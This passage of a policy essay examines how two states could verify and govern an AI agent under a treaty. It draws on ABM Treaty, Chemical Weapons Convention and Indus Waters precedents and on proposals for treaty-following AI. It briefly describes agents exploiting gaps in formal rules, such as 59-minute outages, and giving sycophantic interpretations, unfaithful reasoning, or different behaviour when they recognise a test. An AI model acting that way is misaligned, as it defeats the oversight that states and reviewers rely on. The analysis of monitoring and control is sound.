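| Vocabulary | Yes, for distinctions that someone thinks of | Partly, since a missing variable is easy to overlook | Yes | It can show that the model is too coarse, but not which distinctions to add |
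| Limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the states can trade one limit for another | No |
| Facts | No | Only if both sides hold the records | Sometimes | No |

The reply is strong for dynamics and fairly good for vocabulary. Arguing early and openly about limits helps because the states can bargain, as European governments did over sulphur emissions, but nobody can be shown to be wrong. The reply fails for facts, because when a clinic's computers go down on the night of three takedowns, the states are again arguing about what A's AI did.

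A and B can still prepare for that argument by agreeing in advance which logs count, giving copies to a third state every day, and deciding who loses if a log is missing. For example, the outage wouldn't count against A if B refused to produce the clinic's records, but the states would presume that A's agent caused it if A's gatekeeper had a gap in its own record. These rules wouldn't show what caused the outage, but they would give each side a reason to keep good records.

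### A dispute that no measurement could settle

The reply also assumes that two states reading the same document will understand it the same way. The best-known counterexample is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to limit their defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Article V prohibited them from developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In a statement attached to the treaty, the two sides agreed to discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if any appeared in future.

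In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that came to include work on lasers in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty let the United States develop and test such weapons if they relied on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had argued that the word "currently" limited the definition to the technology of 1972, so Article V didn't cover lasers. He reasoned that if Article V covered them, the attached statement would have had no purpose.

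On the traditional reading, "currently" introduced a list of examples, and Article V covered every technology. The attached statement still had a purpose, because it dealt with fixed land-based defences, the only kind the treaty allowed.

The two readings are easy to write as formulas:

- Traditional: `abm(x) = counters_missiles(x)`
- 1985: `abm(x) = counters_missiles(x) ∧ (interceptor(x) ∨ launcher(x) ∨ radar(x))`

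In both formulas, Article V forbids `x` if `abm(x)` is true and `x` is based at sea, in the air, in space or on a mobile launcher. An orbiting laser that shoots down missiles is illegal under the first formula and legal under the second. Engineers could have tested the laser for years without learning which formula the parties had meant.

The negotiating record and what officials had told the Senate in 1972 were also evidence, but the negotiators themselves disagreed about what it showed. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the new reading, while Paul Nitze, another member, accepted it. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the record and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty on the traditional reading. The Soviet Union rejected the new one from the start.

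American politics settled the dispute over the treaty's meaning. The administration claimed a right to the broad reading but said its programme would keep to the narrow one. Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to it. The treaty's joint commission could discuss compliance but could not impose an answer on either government.

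A dispute over facts under the same treaty ended more cleanly. In 1983 the United States complained about a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and the Soviet government said this one would track objects in space. Members of Congress visited the unfinished site in 1987, and two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. Warmer relations helped settle the dispute, but it also helped that people could inspect the building.

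A formal definition would have prevented the quarrel of 1985 by requiring the negotiators to choose a formula in 1972, though they might not have managed to agree on one. Sofaer argued that the Soviet side had never agreed to prohibit future technologies. If he was right, a formula would have exposed a disagreement that the wording hid, and the two states would have had to settle it or sign a narrower treaty. A joint model for AI would raise the same choice many times, because every term needs a definition that a program can apply.

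Formulas would not have lasted forever either. The negotiators of 1972 could name interceptors, launchers and radars because those existed. A and B can write a condition about servers and clinics, but in ten years their agents may act through devices that neither state has thought of. So A and B would need ways to notice when the model is out of date and to change it.

### Monitors and expiry dates

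The monitors that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend could reveal that A and B's model is wrong, most clearly by detecting an event that the model rules out. Suppose that in the model a takedown affects only the server it targets. If the logs record even one takedown that also cut off the machine next to its target, the model is wrong whatever the value of `p`.

Most predictions are less definite, so a monitor would have to flag events that the model makes very unlikely, and some of those will happen by chance. Suppose the monitor compares 50 measurements a day with the model and raises an alarm when one falls outside the range that the model gives a 99.9% chance. Even a perfect model would lead to about 18 false alarms a year. If the states widen the range to 99.9999%, they can expect one false alarm in 55 years, but the monitor will also miss more real errors. They would need to agree on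 the range beforehand, because after an alarm each state will know which range favors it.

They also need to agree on what happens while they argue about an alarm, because this decides who gains from a long argument. Suppose that a dispute lasts six months:

- If the agent keeps running, A can carry out 100 takedowns and has no reason to hurry.
- If the agent stops, A can carry out none, and B has no reason to hurry.
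- If the agent falls back on the stricter of the two national models, A can carry out 50, because B's own estimate of `p` allows 100 a year.

Under the fallback, A loses half of its takedowns, and B faces a risk that is within the limit by B's own estimate. This gives both some reason to settle. B would have to file its estimate when it signs the agreement, because otherwise it could raise the estimate once the dispute began.

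Who gains from delay also matters if the agent may run only for a limited period before it must pass verification again. If only the certificate expires, a program can renew it without either government's consent. If the model expires too, each government can veto A's agent on every renewal date, and B could use its veto to bargain over something else, such as tariffs. It would make sense for certificates to expire often, perhaps monthly, and for the model to expire only every few years, with the fallback in force if the states miss the renewal date.

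### Changing a list without a new treaty

Most treaties are very hard to amend. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a single vote against an amendment defeats it, and an amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. In their draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that the convention has an easier route for administrative and technical changes.

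States can use this route to change the convention's schedules, which list the chemicals that states have to declare and inspectors look for. The head of the organisation that runs the convention evaluates a proposal, and the organisation's executive council makes a recommendation. If the council recommends the change, it goes through unless a state objects within 90 days. If one does, the member states decide at their conference.

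Nobody changed the schedules for 22 years. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent living in Salisbury, with a Novichok nerve agent, which the schedules didn't list. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents, and Russia proposed additions of its own. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The governments agreed on which chemicals to list while they were still accusing each other over the poisoning.

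It helped that Novichok agents were already illegal as weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. The convention's schedules list chemicals to guide inspections, but toxic chemicals missing from them are still banned as weapons.

A and B could copy this arrangement. A broad promise in ordinary words would bind the two governments, and the verifier would check a formal condition. When someone found a gap in the condition, such as outages that last 59 minutes, A could not claim that the gap made those outages legal, and the governments would only have to amend the condition. The drawback is that they would again be arguing over the ordinary words in any case that fell inside a gap.

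Delay is a bigger problem. Even with worldwide attention, the change took 20 months from the poisoning. In that time, an agent that carries out 200 takedowns a year could use a gap more than 300 times.

### Asking a neutral expert

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives Pakistan most of the water of three western rivers but lets India build hydroelectric plants on them within certain design limits. If the two governments can't settle a technical question, a neutral engineer makes a binding decision. Legal disputes can go to a court of arbitration.

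Pakistan objected to the design of India's Baglihar dam on the Chenab, fearing that India could hold water back or release it suddenly. In 2005 the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, who gave his decision in February 2007. Pakistan thought the reservoir should have no more than about 6 million cubic metres of working storage, and India wanted 37.5 million. Lafitte allowed about 32.6 million. He also required India to lower the top of the dam by 1.5 metres and raise the intake for the turbines by 3 metres. Both governments claimed success and accepted the result.

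One of Lafitte's choices shows that a cautious expert can still favour one side. Pakistan calculated that the largest flood the dam should survive was 14,900 cubic metres a second, and India calculated 16,500. Lafitte took India's figure, partly because climate change might make floods worse. This was the cautious choice for the dam's safety, but it also supported the argument for large gates low in the dam, which Pakistan feared. An expert who chose a high `p` out of caution would likewise be helping B.

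Lafitte also had to interpret the treaty, and he read its design rules in light of modern engineering rather than 1960 practice. His reading allowed India to lower the reservoir a long way to flush out silt. Pakistan regarded the interpretation as a legal question and took a later dispute, over the Kishenganga dam, to a court of arbitration. In 2013 the court restricted such flushing at future plants and held that Lafitte's decision applied only to Baglihar.

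When another dispute arose, the two countries disagreed about who should judge it. India asked for a neutral expert and Pakistan asked for a court, and in 2022 the World Bank appointed both. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended its participation in the treaty.

As the sceptic predicts, the dispute moved from the dam to the rules and then to the referee. That took decades, though, and in the meantime Lafitte settled the Baglihar design in 21 months. A neutral expert could do the same for `p` if B allowed tests on its networks. The states would need to say in writing that the expert may determine `p` but may not change the 1% limit or the definition of a civilian service. They would also need to name the person who decides whether a question is one the expert may settle.

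### A technical body with power over definitions

A standing body could act faster than an expert appointed for each dispute. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, include one in their draft treaty. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop all states from building artificial superintelligence, which MIRI expects to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with present methods.

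The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft limits the computation used in training instead. It prohibits training an AI with more than 10^24 computing operations, and inspectors must approve any training run above 10^22. Unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. A and B could similarly agree to treat any takedown outside the gatekeeper as an attack, whatever A intended.

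Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps pre-empt disputes over qualitative wording, and they cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. The precedent is awkward because there was a long dispute over how to measure a test. Operations should be easier to count than kilotons, since American and Chinese inspectors would be in the data centre instead of monitoring from another continent. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so the draft also sets a counting rule, which uses either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

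The technical body, under a director-general, could propose changes to definitions and technical rules. In urgent cases, the director-general could immediately change the computing thresholds or the boundaries of prohibited research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto any change. Changing the purpose of an article would require a formal amendment, approved by consensus in the council. A conference of all the parties would review the treaty every three years.

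This is a sensible division of labour. If A and B had such a body, its head could tighten the condition the day someone discovered the 59-minute outages. If the change turned out to be a mistake, or a manoeuvre by B, A would lose about 16 takedowns before it could veto the change. But A could also use its veto to reopen the gap on the thirty-first day.

The draft handles disputes less well. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't settle the complaint, it goes to the executive council. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but in a dispute between the United States and China, the council would consist of those two states. Its decisions need consensus, so the accused state could block both a finding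 against itself and an inspection of a suspected site.

The draft's provisions for what could follow a deadlock are more alarming. If a party has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, the draft permits "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage and military strikes on computing facilities. The parties would agree not to treat these actions as aggression if they met requirements such as necessity and proportionality. The council would review them afterwards, again by consensus. In the case that matters most, then, each state would judge for itself whether its actions met the requirements. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way anyway, and that spelling out the conditions makes abuse harder. They may be right, but a disagreement over a technical threshold could still lead to an attack on a data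 centre.

MIRI doesn't expect states to adopt the whole treaty at once, and suggests that the United States and China begin with a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The question of what counts as an attack would therefore come up at the first stage.

### Agents that interpret the treaty themselves

All these procedures assume that people keep a formal condition up to date. Another possibility is to give the AI agent the treaty itself. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on international law, proposes that states design their agents to obey instructions loyally but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. The concern is that a loyal but lawless agent might break a treaty without orders whenever this seemed to help its government, and that other states would find it hard to tell whether the government had ordered the violation.

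The paper describes one way in which such an agent could work, using models that write out their reasoning before they act:

1. The agent looks for possible conflicts between the treaty and its goal or planned steps.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works through the plausible interpretations.
3. If the text isn't clear enough, it can consult other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body that the treaty sets up, and rank the interpretations.
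4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty or the arbitral body has defined as acceptable.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another way to do the job.

The agent could interpret a treaty by following the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which terms are read in good faith and in their ordinary meaning, in context, and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The paper recommends that treaties state their purpose clearly, because an agent that sees only a list of specific limits may find ways around them. The 59-minute outages exploit this weakness of formal conditions by satisfying the one-hour rule while defeating its purpose, and a reader who considers that purpose has a chance of catching them. States could also write far longer and more detailed treaties than diplomats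 are used to, down to separate rules for a single military base or undersea cable, because an agent can consult the whole text before each action.

AI systems have become fairly good at writing legal arguments. In the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law moot court, judges who didn't know the source gave AI-written briefs average to superior marks, including some near-perfect ones. They found the briefs clear and well organised but weaker in substantive analysis.

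The main difficulty is that a loyal agent may read the treaty as its government would like. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which tends to make the models agree with the user. An agent trained this way might offer a strained interpretation, or assume unlikely facts that make its plan legal. The paper warns that the agents of different states could then adopt opposite interpretations of the same text. If Washington and Moscow had had such agents in 1985, the American one might have found Sofaer's argument persuasive and the Soviet one might have found it absurd. The risk is greater if agents rely on versions in different languages that don't quite match.

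B also cannot rely on the reasoning that A's agent writes down. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models to identify rules of customary international law, which depend on what states do and believe themselves bound to do. The models described the correct method, but further questioning showed that they had done a general literature search, which drew on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit organisations. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states might accept an agent anyway if they had tested it on many cases and agreed with its conclusions, much as people trust a judge whose rulings are consistent. But this works only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests, and the paper acknowledges that models sometimes act differently when they recognise a test.

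The paper relies on people to correct the agents. An agent's interpretation guides only its own behaviour. Independent human experts, possibly on the arbitral body whose rulings the agents consult, would keep final authority over what the treaty means. Lawyers would also help to train the agents and would review them in use. But lawyers may favour some rules over others because of their specialism, and a very capable agent might justify a bad interpretation so skilfully that no reviewer spots the flaw. The paper concedes that today's agents are probably too unreliable for the scheme.

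A and B could reduce the danger by letting the agent's interpretation block actions but never authorize them. A takedown would have to pass the formal check first, and the agent would then decide whether the treaty forbids it anyway. If the agent read the treaty too generously, the formal check would still apply, so B would be no worse off than without the second step. A would lose the takedowns that its own agent declined.

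Such agents would also make it faster to correct a mistake. Once the arbitral body had ruled that a run of 59-minute outages is an attack, both states' agents could take the ruling into account the same day, while diplomats worked on the amendment. The two governments would still have to agree on who sits on that body, and India and Pakistan could not agree on who should hear their case.
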